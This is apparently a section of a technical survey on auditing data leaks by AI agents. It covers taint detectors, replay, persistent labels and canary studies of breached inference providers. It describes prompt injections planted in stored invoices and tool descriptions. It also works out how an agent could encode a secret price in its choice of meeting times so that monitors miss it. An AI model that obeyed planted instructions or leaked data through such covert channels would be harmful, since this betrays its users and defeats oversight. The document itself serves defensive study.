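As with model judges, false alarms can outnumber real ones when leaks are rare. If a share *b* of runs contains a leak, and a detector has recall *r* and raises false alarms in a share *f* of the other runs, then

share of alarms that are real = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

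NeuroTaint's results give *r* = 0.935 and *f* = 16/200 = 0.08. For 1,000 runs, the expected numbers are:

| Runs with a leak | Leaks found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 467.5 | 40.0 | 92% |
| 100 | 93.5 | 72.0 | 56% |
| 10 | 9.4 | 79.2 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 79.9 | 1.2% |

If one run in 1,000 leaks data, about one alarm in 86 is real, so an auditor would have to examine about 80 harmless runs to find that leak.

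The false-alarm rate in practice could be higher or lower than 8%, because the developers deliberately chose difficult cases for many of the scenarios without a flow. If every harmless run resembled the 186 scenarios in which NeuroTaint raised two false alarms, about one alarm in 12 would be real. If every harmless run resembled the 14 with overlapping topics, NeuroTaint would flag all of them and its alarms would be useless. An assistant that works through mail about a single contract may be closer to the second case.

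NeuroTaint reports permitted flows as well as leaks, but the calculation counts every correct alarm as a leak. A proper summary of E1, for example, is a permitted flow from the mailbox to Marco. The auditor has to compare each reported flow with the list of people allowed to read the source, or permitted flows will outnumber the leaks.

Priya's complaint makes a leak more likely in this run than in one picked at random. Suppose that, before opening the log, the auditor thinks it equally likely that Marco learned the price from the assistant or from somewhere else. At NeuroTaint's measured rates, an alarm linking E2 to the email would raise the probability that the assistant told him from 50% to 92%, and the absence of an alarm would lower it to about 7%. NeuroTaint is therefore much better suited to investigating a particular suspicion than to searching thousands of runs for unnoticed leaks.

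Screening the alarms with a second model may help. NeuroTaint's developers gave all 203 flagged scenarios to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether each action was unsafe enough to block. The model kept 179 of the 187 real flows and dismissed all 16 false alarms. But even with no false alarms in 200 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if one run in 1,000 leaked data, only about one alarm in 18 would be real. The model also received each scenario's identifier and type of flow, which may have given away some of the answers.

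### Rerunning the agent instead of asking a model

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) answers the counterfactual question by experiment. The program returns to a chosen step of a recorded run, lets the same model decide again, and repeats this many times. It can also replace a tool's result, so an auditor could rerun Dana's task with a different price in E2. It then compares how often the bad outcome occurs.

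This method can also find the step at which a leak became unavoidable. Suppose the assistant searched the mailbox, saved a draft that contained the price, and then emailed the draft to Marco. Suppose also that it includes the price in half of all drafts. The reruns would give these results:

| Step the assistant repeats | Reruns that leak the price |
|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | 50% |
| Write the draft | 50% |
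| Send the draft | 100% |

Repeating the search appears to matter only because the assistant then also writes a new draft. Shah's rule therefore selects writing the draft, the latest step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference.

Sometimes two steps cause a failure only in combination. In one of Shah's tests, the failure required both steps to go wrong, and each went wrong 30% of the time when repeated. The failure rate was therefore 100% with both steps kept as recorded, 30% with one repeated, and 9% with both repeated. Repeating either step alone lowered the rate by 70 percentage points, so the two separate effects add up to 140 points, more than the 91-point effect of repeating both.

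Shah divides the total with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages what keeping one step as recorded adds to the failure rate, first when the program repeats the other step and then when it keeps the other step too:

½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1.00 − 0.30)] = 0.455.

The program's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct value for each step.

Shah validated the method on small artificial examples with known causes, so how well it explains real leaks is still unmeasured. The method also requires simulated tools, since a rerun must not email Marco again. Commercial model services can give different outputs for the same input even when the user sets randomness to zero, so the program reports how often its replay matches the original actions.

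Shah's case against using a model as judge is based on Who&When, a benchmark on which the best judge identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14% of the time. This result is a reason to test the judge's answer with reruns when a case is serious. It is not an estimate of NeuroTaint's accuracy, because picking one step out of a long run by several agents is harder than answering yes or no about one source.

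Other systems combine these methods or apply them at a different time. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step and reruns the rest if software can execute it, and otherwise predicts the result. *AttriGuard* (2026) works while the agent is running. Before each tool call, it has the agent decide again with the influence of outside text weakened, and blocks the call if the agent no longer makes a similar one. This could stop the diverted summary, but an assistant that misjudged what Marco may know would probably quote the price both times. *ExpGuard* (2026) runs its replays in advance and trains a predictor on the results, so it doesn't have to rerun the agent before each decision.

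### AgentArmor's dependency graph

*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the record of a run like a program. For each tool call, a language model reads the earlier prompts, tool results and reasoning, and identifies which led to the choice of tool and which supplied each value. In Dana's run, a link from E2 to the body of the email would indicate an explicit flow, while a link from E2 to the decision to propose a meeting would indicate an implicit one.

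AgentArmor also keeps a register of tool effects that may not appear in the agent's conversation. For example, the command that copies a software project also creates a folder on the computer. AgentArmor adds these effects to the graph, combines the labels along the graph's links and checks them before each tool call. An auditor could build the same kind of graph after a run, but the published tests measure how well AgentArmor blocks attacks.

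In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentArmor caught 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and wrongly stopped 2% of harmless cases. At those rates, if one run in 1,000 contained an attack, about one alarm in 22 would be real. AgentArmor caught only 40% of the simplest attacks, which put a plain command in the text. In many of these, the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a file, so AgentArmor trusted whatever the file contained. Operators can turn this trust off, but AgentArmor then blocks more legitimate work.

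AgentArmor depends on a model to draw the links, and its developers acknowledge that an attack could exploit mistakes in that model's reasoning. In a later survey of prompt injection, which shares only its first author with *AgentArmor*, Wang and colleagues similarly write that it is hard to ensure such judgements are reliable.

Even a correct graph may not separate an attack from ordinary work. The survey tested eight defences, not including AgentArmor, on tasks where the agent is supposed to choose its next action based on information it retrieves. The defences did little to stop attackers who falsified that information. If Dana asks her assistant to cancel the site visit when rain is forecast, the cancellation depends on the forecast whether it is true or forged, so the auditor has to check the forecast itself.

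### Reconstruction without a model's judgement

*AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses no language model in its analysis. It connects events only if the log explicitly links them, for example through an identifier shared by a tool request and its result. Similar wording or closeness in time is not enough. AgentTriage compares the action with a policy fixed before the run, cites the log entries behind each conclusion and, if a required entry is missing, reports that the evidence is insufficient.

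An analysis takes about 6 to 12 milliseconds, and anyone with the same log, policy and software version gets the same answer. This is useful if Dana's employer and Marco's employer dispute what happened. But NeuroTaint's counterfactual answers could change when someone repeats the question.

AgentTriage got the whole diagnosis right in 85.8% of 120 test cases, compared with 68.3% for a model judge given the same evidence and required answer format. A diagnosis counted as right only if the action, its outcome, the relevant values and the cited evidence were all correct. About 3.6% of AgentTriage's individual claims lacked proper support. The test did not measure whether AgentTriage could trace paraphrases or implicit flows, which Ying and colleagues leave to a separate analysis.

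For Dana's run, AgentTriage could establish that the assistant sent an email, as well as the email's recipient and text. It could identify the diverted summary by the forbidden address. It probably could not attribute the price to E2, even if the email quoted the figure exactly, because the model wrote the email and no software recorded the figure being copied from one field to another. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent wrote a user's text into a file word for word, and AgentTriage still marked the origin of the file's content as unverified.

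AgentTriage also requires preparation before the run. Two of the five agent frameworks tested supplied no identifier linking a tool request to its result, so the researchers' software had to add one during the run. If Dana's employer had not installed such software, the auditor might be unable to prove which of two similar requests to email Marco had succeeded.

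## Stored memory, other agents and outside services

On Monday, Dana asks her assistant to read Priya's email, E2, and save the main points in her notes. The note includes the reserve price. On Thursday, in a new session, she asks the assistant to update Marco on the Harbour contract. It finds the note and tells Marco that the reserve is 480,000.

Each run looks acceptable on its own. On Monday, the assistant copied into Dana's own notes text that she was allowed to read. On Thursday, it emailed the person she had named and never opened E2. If the notes app stores the text without its label, {Dana, Priya}, and the checker treats unlabelled text as unrestricted, the checker will allow the email to Marco. An auditor with only Thursday's log can see that the price came from the note, but not that Priya had supplied it in confidence.

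To connect the runs, the auditor also needs Monday's log, and both logs need to contain the same identifier for the note. If both also hold a hash of the note's text, matching hashes show that nobody edited the note in between. NeuroTaint's tests included flows between sessions, but a tracing tool can do little if the organisation has deleted Monday's log.

### Labels that outlast the session

The simplest remedy is to store the label with the note and restore it when the assistant reads the note. Thursday's context then gets the label {Dana, Priya}, and the check blocks the email to Marco. If the assistant later merges several notes, the merged note needs the join of their labels.

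If the notes app can't store labels, the company can give the same label to everything the assistant reads back from the app. The company then also has to limit what the assistant saves there. If *R* is the set of people who may read text from the app, the assistant may save a text with allowed readers *L* only if *R* ⊆ *L*. With *R* = {Dana}, the assistant can save the price, but on Thursday it can't send Marco anything from the notes, even a harmless date. With *R* = {Dana, Marco}, it can send him the notes but can't save the price in them.

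Outside services are harder to cover because they can return data in a new form. Stanley and colleagues designed GAAP to keep its record of disclosures across tasks. If an agent gives an airline a passport number, the airline's confirmation gets the passport number's label even when the agent retrieves it in a later task. The other label-tracking systems they compared follow data only within one task or, in CaMeL's case, within one program. GAAP's method can cause label creep, because once a service has received many private items, everything it returns may get all their labels.

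Integrity labels have to persist too. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user has an agent fetch an invoice on Monday and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The agent might obey the stored instruction, or it might do exactly what the user asked and pay the attacker's account. Removing the instruction from the stored text would prevent only the first outcome.

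### How SPA carries results forward

SPA, Girrens and Wang's plan-first agent, shows its planning model a description of each stored result, but never the result itself. Dana's two requests would go like this:

1. On Monday, the planner receives Dana's request, the list of tools and the descriptions of any stored results. In a single call, it writes a complete plan: search for Priya's email, have a quarantined model extract the main points, and show them to Dana. It also writes down the purpose of each step and what the result will represent. It has not read any email, so the text of E2 or E3 cannot influence these descriptions.
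2. Software checks that the plan is well formed, then computes a label for every result from the step's inputs and the policy for the tool. If a tool call would break a policy, the request ends there.
3. An interpreter runs the plan exactly as written.
4. SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and its description.
5. On Thursday, the planner reads a description such as "main points of Priya's Harbour email", without the figure. It writes a plan that retrieves the stored text and emails it to Marco.
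6. The checker restores the stored label. If the decision to retrieve the text depended on other protected data, the checker joins that data's label to it.
7. If the email tool may not receive text with this label, SPA rejects the plan before anything runs. The planner gets no explanation and no second attempt, so it cannot keep adjusting the plan until one version passes.

The check also covers conditions written into the plan. If the plan proposes a meeting only when the reserve price is below 500,000, the proposal gets the reserve price's label, even though it doesn't contain the price.

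SPA would still be a poor fit for Dana's mailbox. It computes labels before the search runs, so the label depends on the mail tool and not on which messages the search finds. E1 and E2 would get the same label, even though Marco is allowed to read only E1. SPA also sets one confidentiality limit for each tool, whoever the recipient is. A limit that keeps the price from Marco would also stop the assistant from sending it to Priya, who wrote it. Girrens and Wang suggest labels on individual fields as future work.

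The stored label also protects a result only if it is read back from SPA's own store. If the assistant saves the price in an ordinary notes app on Monday and reads it back through a tool on Thursday, the text gets whatever label the policy assigns to that tool. An auditor has to check that this label is at least as strict as the label on anything the assistant could have saved there.

### What SPA's tests measured

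AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, so Girrens and Wang built AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each of the original 97 tasks into two to five requests. They planted the attacks at the start of each sequence and kept the stored results between requests. GPT-5.4 nano served as both the planner and the quarantined model.

| What the planner could read of stored results | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
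|---|---|---|---|
| Values and descriptions | Off | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Descriptions only | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Descriptions only | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The last figure, 0.2%, probably overstates the failures because it includes two runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan. If this test had as many attack runs as the single-request version (949), 0.2% is about two runs, so it is possible that no attack succeeded.

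The low rates in the other rows call for caution. Letting the planner read stored values, which SPA is designed to prevent, raised the attack rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Girrens and Wang explain that their attack is a weak test of delayed injection, because most of the planted instructions never became part of a later plan, even when the planner could read them. The results are therefore limited evidence about attacks written to wait for a later request, and even more limited evidence about Dana's note, which leaks without an attacker.

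There is better evidence that descriptions are enough to find stored results. When an earlier request had stored a suitable result, the later plan retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without label checks and 89.9% with them. If missing results count as failures, the rates are 80.1% and 73.4%.

### Tools that collect data from other tools

An agent's tools share its context even when different companies make them. The context usually includes each tool's name, description and input format. Girrens and Wang point out that a malicious description can lead the model to choose or misuse a compromised tool before any tool has returned data. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of threat "cross-tool harvesting and polluting".

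Suppose Dana installs a currency converter whose description contains an instruction to include the full text of any related message. When she asks for the reserve price in euros, the assistant reads E2 and passes all of it to the converter. Neither her request nor her mail contains an injection. The tool-call log shows that the converter received far more than one number, which should make an auditor suspicious. To explain why, the auditor needs the description from that day, because the tool's maker could have changed it since.

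SPA has an optional mode that hides these descriptions from the planner. One model infers the abilities a task needs from the request alone, the planner writes its plan around those abilities, and software matches each one to an installed tool. On AgentDojo-MQ, this matching failed in about 76% of runs. The agent completed 12.6% of tasks without label checks and 9.7% with them, so the mode is not yet practical with the model tested.

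Hiding a description also does not restrain a malicious tool once the software has chosen it. A label check is more useful here because it can block E2 from reaching a converter that may receive only public data. SPA can also run a tool in a container without network access, which would suit a converter that only does arithmetic, but not a mail tool.

### Handing data to another agent

Suppose Dana's assistant asks another company's scheduling agent to arrange the site visit and passes E2 along. The label {Dana, Priya} then protects the price only if the other agent receives the label, applies it to whatever it makes from E2 and checks it before acting. Microsoft's labels for the Model Context Protocol let tools send labels but do not make the receiver enforce them. The two companies also have to agree on what the label means, since "Priya" may be someone else in the other company's records.

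If one employer runs both agents, its auditor can examine both checkers and join the logs. Dana's employer is unlikely to have that access to another company's systems. Without it, the safe rule is to treat the handover as a disclosure to the company that runs the other agent. That company is not an allowed reader of E2, so the assistant should send only the time of the visit, after Priya has agreed to release it.

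The sender also has to know who will receive the data. In the tool annotations that Stanley and colleagues designed for GAAP, saving a file to cloud storage discloses it to the storage company, while sending an email discloses it to the mail company and the recipient. They propose a library of annotations that anyone can inspect. Even a careful annotation will omit any company its writer doesn't know about.

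### Prompts in other companies' systems

Auditors can easily overlook the company that runs the model as a recipient of data. The model receives the whole context at every step, so if Dana's employer uses a hosted model, the price reaches another company before the assistant requests an email to Marco. SPA applies no destination policy to its quarantined model, on the grounds that the model has no tools and no outside effects. That reasoning does not cover a model hosted by a company that is not allowed to read the data.

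*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an unusually large test of what happens to such data. Moore's team at the industrial security company Dragos planted canaries in about two million prompts. They found that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen and privacy settings had been ignored.

Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the team sent prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. When anyone used a link or credential, Dragos knew that someone had read the prompt containing it.

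None of the three breached providers knew of the theft until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. Within hours, the thieves were trying out some of these keys. They also looked for further credentials and attempted to create their own user accounts. The providers were also processing real customers' requests, so Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

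Some prompts leaked without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace that passes each request to the cheapest reseller. A reseller who turned on logging could read and keep customers' prompts. Separately, the systems of one Chinese AI lab opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They also opened links from about two thirds of the prompts marked to forbid data collection or to request "zero data retention", a setting under which a provider does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing.

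A customer can audit a request only until the first outside company receives it. Dana's employer would have the same transcript, tool-call log and network log whether or not someone later stole the prompt. The request may pass through several companies, and each can read all of it. A retention setting is a promise about routine storage, and some requests stolen in two of the breaches had that setting. Dragos could see beyond the first company only because the people who obtained the canaries used them on systems Dragos was monitoring.

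The study gives little basis for judging any particular provider, because Dragos did not name the three that attackers had breached. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, removed three of them after the findings. It also links to security notices from three providers: Novita, Phala and Together. The announcement does not establish that the removed providers are the ones that published notices or the ones Dragos found breached. OpenRouter also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, which are providers' access points for particular models. Some lost the status purely as a precaution, so its loss is not evidence of a leak. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

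The use of a canary AWS key is strong evidence of theft, but a visit to a canary link is weaker evidence because a security scanner can open links automatically. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that the AI company MiniMax gave this explanation for such visits on 24 November. MiniMax said its monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ones marked zero retention, and had opened some of them. It disabled the system on the routes where it had confirmed the problem, and reported no other sign of disclosure to third parties in the requests it checked. The explanation accounts for the visits, but the system had still stored links from requests that were supposed to leave no record.

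The totals also cannot be used to estimate a typical customer's risk. A couple of hundred keys out of two million prompts is about 0.01%, but a customer of the breached provider during those periods in October could have lost every request.

Dragos recommends that developers plant canary credentials in their own prompts and treat any use of one as an incident. If each stolen canary has a 1% chance of being used, independently of the others, a thief who takes 200 has an 87% chance of setting off at least one alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), but a thief who takes ten has only about a 10% chance. If an employer plants only a few canaries, the absence of alarms is therefore weak evidence that nobody read its prompts. A stolen reserve price would not set off an alarm, because a rival bidder can use it without logging in anywhere.

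## Covert and side channels

Suppose Dana also lets her assistant arrange meetings with Marco. For each meeting, it finds eight times that suit everyone equally well and picks one. If someone has planted an instruction that ties this choice to the reserve price, Marco can learn a little about the price from each invitation, provided he knows the rule. The assistant never writes the price, and it sends only proper invitations to a person Dana chose.

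### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can pass information only to the program that called it. For example, a customer might have to give confidential data to a service that someone else wrote. Lampson warned that if the service leaks the data, there will generally be "no indication" of it.

Lampson listed three kinds of channel through which a program can leak information. Storage channels include files that other programs can read. Legitimate channels include the bill that a service sends for its work. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is, were not intended to carry information at all. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, adds that a timing channel conveys information by when something happens rather than what happens.

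Dana's invitation resembles the bill in Lampson's scheme because both are legitimate outputs whose details can carry extra information. "Covert channel" here has the wider meaning of any way of conveying information through something not meant to carry it, including the choice of a meeting time.

In a covert channel, a sender deliberately passes information to a receiver who can interpret it. In a side channel, an observer learns something that nobody meant to send, for example from the size of encrypted messages. An implicit flow, such as a meeting proposal that depends on the price, may occur without intent. If a planted instruction set that condition so that Marco would learn the price, the same proposal uses a covert channel. The log entry can be identical in both cases, so the auditor has to look for evidence of intent elsewhere, such as in the text of E3.

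### How much a few invitations can carry

A channel's capacity is the most information a receiver can gain, on average, per use. An agent that can freely choose among eight times for an invitation can convey log₂ 8 = 3 bits per invitation, provided the invitation arrives unchanged.

Suppose Marco knows only that the reserve price is a whole number below 524,288. That leaves 2¹⁹ possibilities, so identifying the price takes 19 bits. Six invitations allow only 8⁶ = 262,144 combinations of times, so it takes seven, which allow 8⁷ = 2,097,152.

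Marco could learn something useful much sooner, because one invitation can narrow the price to an eighth of the range, from 458,752 to 524,287. If he knows that the price is in whole thousands, only 525 values are possible, and four invitations can identify it.

The reserve price does not appear in these invitations, so no pattern, canary or model judge will detect it there. From the log alone, an auditor may not be able to tell whether the seven invitation times were chosen by a code or arbitrarily. Reruns with a different reserve price could expose the code, though the auditor might need many of them.

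Capacity is an upper limit on how much the assistant conveyed, and is not evidence that it conveyed anything.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Researchers have measured side channels in working AI systems. Encryption hides what a message contains, but an internet provider or anyone on the same Wi-Fi network can still record the size, timing and direction of each packet. Many chatbots send each token as soon as the model generates it, so packet sizes can reveal the lengths of words. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a study by Weiss and colleagues that used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%. Major providers now group tokens and pad the packets to hide the lengths.

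Agents reveal more through their network traffic than chatbots do because they work in stages. A web search produces one burst of traffic for the retrieval and another for the summary, and image generation produces a pause and then a large transfer. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded 7,311 conversations with 50 popular customised versions of ChatGPT. They divided each recording into 1,800 time slices, counted the packets and bytes travelling each way, and trained a neural network to recognise which agent was in use. The network achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.866 out of a maximum of 1. The score was 0.848 when users might also be talking to agents outside the 50.

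The conditions favoured the observer. Each user talked to one agent at a time, the observer could tell when the conversation began, and the researchers wrote prompts to trigger each agent's special functions. A busy office network would probably be harder to analyse.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used. The right category was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations well suited to language models, and for 69.1% of 49 real participants. The result for real people is weaker than it looks, because 33 of the 49 belonged to the three largest categories, so always guessing those three would have been right for 67.3%. The participants also reported their preferences in a survey, and the researchers simulated the errors that would come from identifying agents by their traffic.

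In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) studied teams of two to five agents working on ten types of task, including contract analysis. A classifier identified the type of task from the traffic between the agents and their model with about 85% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 66.5% or 78.0% with only one agent's traffic, depending on how the team was organised. Accuracy fell to 52% when the classifier was trained on teams organised differently. All the agents used the same small model on the researchers' own server, so accuracy could differ for commercial services.

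An observer might therefore learn that Dana's assistant is analysing a contract. Neither experiment tried to recover a figure such as the reserve price.

The sites an agent visits can reveal what its user asked. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied agents that run on the user's computer but search the web, typically visiting 70 to 140 sites per question. An observer who saw only the site names used a language model to reconstruct the question. On 20 test questions, a model judge scored the reconstructions 0.77 out of 1 for matching the question's purpose and 0.52 for matching its specific subjects.

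An auditor can use the same signals. *ANT* (2026) provides a dataset for identifying agents' tasks and behaviour from encrypted traffic, so that organisations can oversee agents without reading their content. *Detecting Shadow AI* lists the drawbacks of this approach. The organisation needs a recording point on the network and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and the result is only probable and does not identify the user or program responsible. Inferring topics also comes close to reading the content, which the approach was meant to avoid.

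### What clicks and navigation reveal

A website is another observer, since it can record everything the agent does on its pages. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to find a surveyor on a property website. The assistant types only "harbour survey", but it also sets the price filter to 450,000–500,000, which gives the website a good estimate of the reserve.

Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (*SPILLage*, 2026) measured this kind of disclosure in 1,080 runs on Amazon and eBay. Each of their 180 shopping tasks mixed facts the agent needed with facts it didn't. For example, a user looking for glucose test strips might also mention a recent divorce. The agent could reveal the divorce by typing it or by clicking on a filter for divorce party supplies. The researchers counted a disclosure as explicit if the text or the clicked item named the fact, and as implicit if an observer would have to infer it.

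On Amazon, GPT-4o running in the Browser-Use framework made 905 explicit disclosures through clicks and other navigation, and 182 through typing. The researchers base their claim that behaviour reveals five times as much as text on these counts. Including implicit disclosures, the totals are 950 through navigation and 507 through typing, a ratio of less than two. On eBay, the same agent disclosed more by typing (120) than by navigation (86). Navigation is clearly an important channel, but its share of disclosures depends on the site and the agent.

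A log of typed text would miss the disclosures made by navigation. To find them, an auditor needs the label of every filter, link and product the agent selected. Telling the agent to avoid irrelevant information may not help. When the researchers tried this, disclosures rose from 58.9 to 86.0 per 100 actions, though they tested it on only 13 invented users.

### Channels that the main methods exclude

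Costa and colleagues state that FIDES's guarantee does not cover leaks through timing or packet length. They also assume that attackers cannot directly observe the exchanges between the agent and its language model. Someone who measures the encrypted traffic to a hosted model can still learn the timing and approximate size of those exchanges.

FIDES can still block coded invitations that the planner writes after reading E2, if its policy requires Marco to be an allowed reader. A policy that releases any answer chosen from a short fixed list would let them through, because the meeting time is chosen from a list of eight.

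*Ghost in the Agent* excludes information hidden in the encoding of text and attacks that use images, so a NeuroTaint audit that finds nothing does not rule out either. NeuroTaint's counterfactual question could in principle link a meeting time to E2, but a model would have to predict which of eight equally good times the assistant would otherwise have picked. FlowSeal's checker would probably approve the invitations. Shim and colleagues also exclude traffic analysis.

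### Limits that need no detection

Lampson's own remedy does not depend on recognising a hidden message. As *A Note on the Confinement Problem* describes it, the caller must be able to determine everything a confined program puts into each channel, and supervising software must make the program comply. Dana's company could apply the idea in several ways:

| Limit | What invitations can still convey | Cost |
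|---|---|---|
| Only Marco may receive them | 3 bits each through the meeting time | Dana has to approve anyone new |
| Fixed wording, sent only at 17:00 | 3 bits each through the meeting time | No personal notes, and a delay of up to a day |
| Calendar software picks the time | At most 1 bit per opportunity, through whether one goes out | The software ignores preferences nobody has written down |
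| At most two a week | 6 bits a week through the meeting times | Urgent changes may have to wait |

#### Fewer destinations

Restricting an agent's destinations reduces the number of people who could receive a message and how much the agent reveals by choosing among destinations. In Jeong and colleagues' tests, reports based on only 10% of the usual sites were rated almost as useful as reports based on all of them (8.54 compared with 8.55), while the observer's score for recovering the question's purpose fell from 0.77 to 0.61. With 2% of the sites, the observer's score fell to 0.35, but the usefulness rating also fell, to 7.65.

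Running one decoy question alongside the real one also lowered the observer's score to 0.61. But each decoy means paying for another research task, so visiting fewer sites is the cheaper defence when the task allows it.

#### Fixed formats and timings

Giving every packet the same size is not enough to hide an agent's task. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all information about size and volume, their classifier still identified the task 54.0% to 58.7% of the time from timing and the pattern of exchanges. Hiding the timing and pattern as well requires delaying real packets and sending dummy ones. Zhang and colleagues note that this adds traffic and delay, and that nobody has yet established the best balance between protection and performance.

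Unlike harmless dummy packets, dummy invitations would confuse Marco. Without them, sending real invitations at a fixed time hides when the assistant decided to invite him, but not whether it did.

#### Choices made by ordinary code

The meeting time conveys nothing about the price if calendar software always picks the earliest time when both people are free and the assistant cannot alter the calendar entries that the software uses.

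Partial control is much weaker. If the software replaces a random half of the assistant's choices with times drawn at random from the eight, Marco receives the time the assistant intended with probability 9/16 and each of the other seven with probability 1/16. The capacity falls from 3 bits per invitation to about 0.78, so even the most efficient code would need about 24 invitations to convey 19 bits reliably. The replacement delays the leak without preventing it, and it leaves Dana no worse off only because all eight times were equally good.

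#### Caps on volume

A cap also slows a leak without stopping it. At two invitations a week, the assistant would need four weeks to send the seven that could reveal the price. The cap has to cover rescheduled meetings as well as new ones, because each change gives the assistant another choice.

Limits work better in combination. If calendar software picks the time and the assistant may send one standard invitation each working day, the assistant can convey at most one bit a day by choosing whether to send it. Conveying nineteen bits would take almost four weeks. If Dana decides when to hold each meeting, the assistant has no choice left to make. An auditor who has confirmed that such limits were in force can calculate the maximum amount of information the invitations could have revealed, without having to find a message.

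Free text has no such limit, so strict rules for invitations achieve little if the assistant has read E2 and may also write Marco a summary. Keeping the price away from the model that makes the choices is more reliable, and it can be done without reducing task success much. When Roh and colleagues removed irrelevant facts from the request before the agent started, task success fell in only one of 12 settings, by 3.3 percentage points, and rose by up to 17.9 points in the others. However, they already knew which facts were irrelevant. In Dana's mailbox, someone or something has to decide that before the assistant reads E2.
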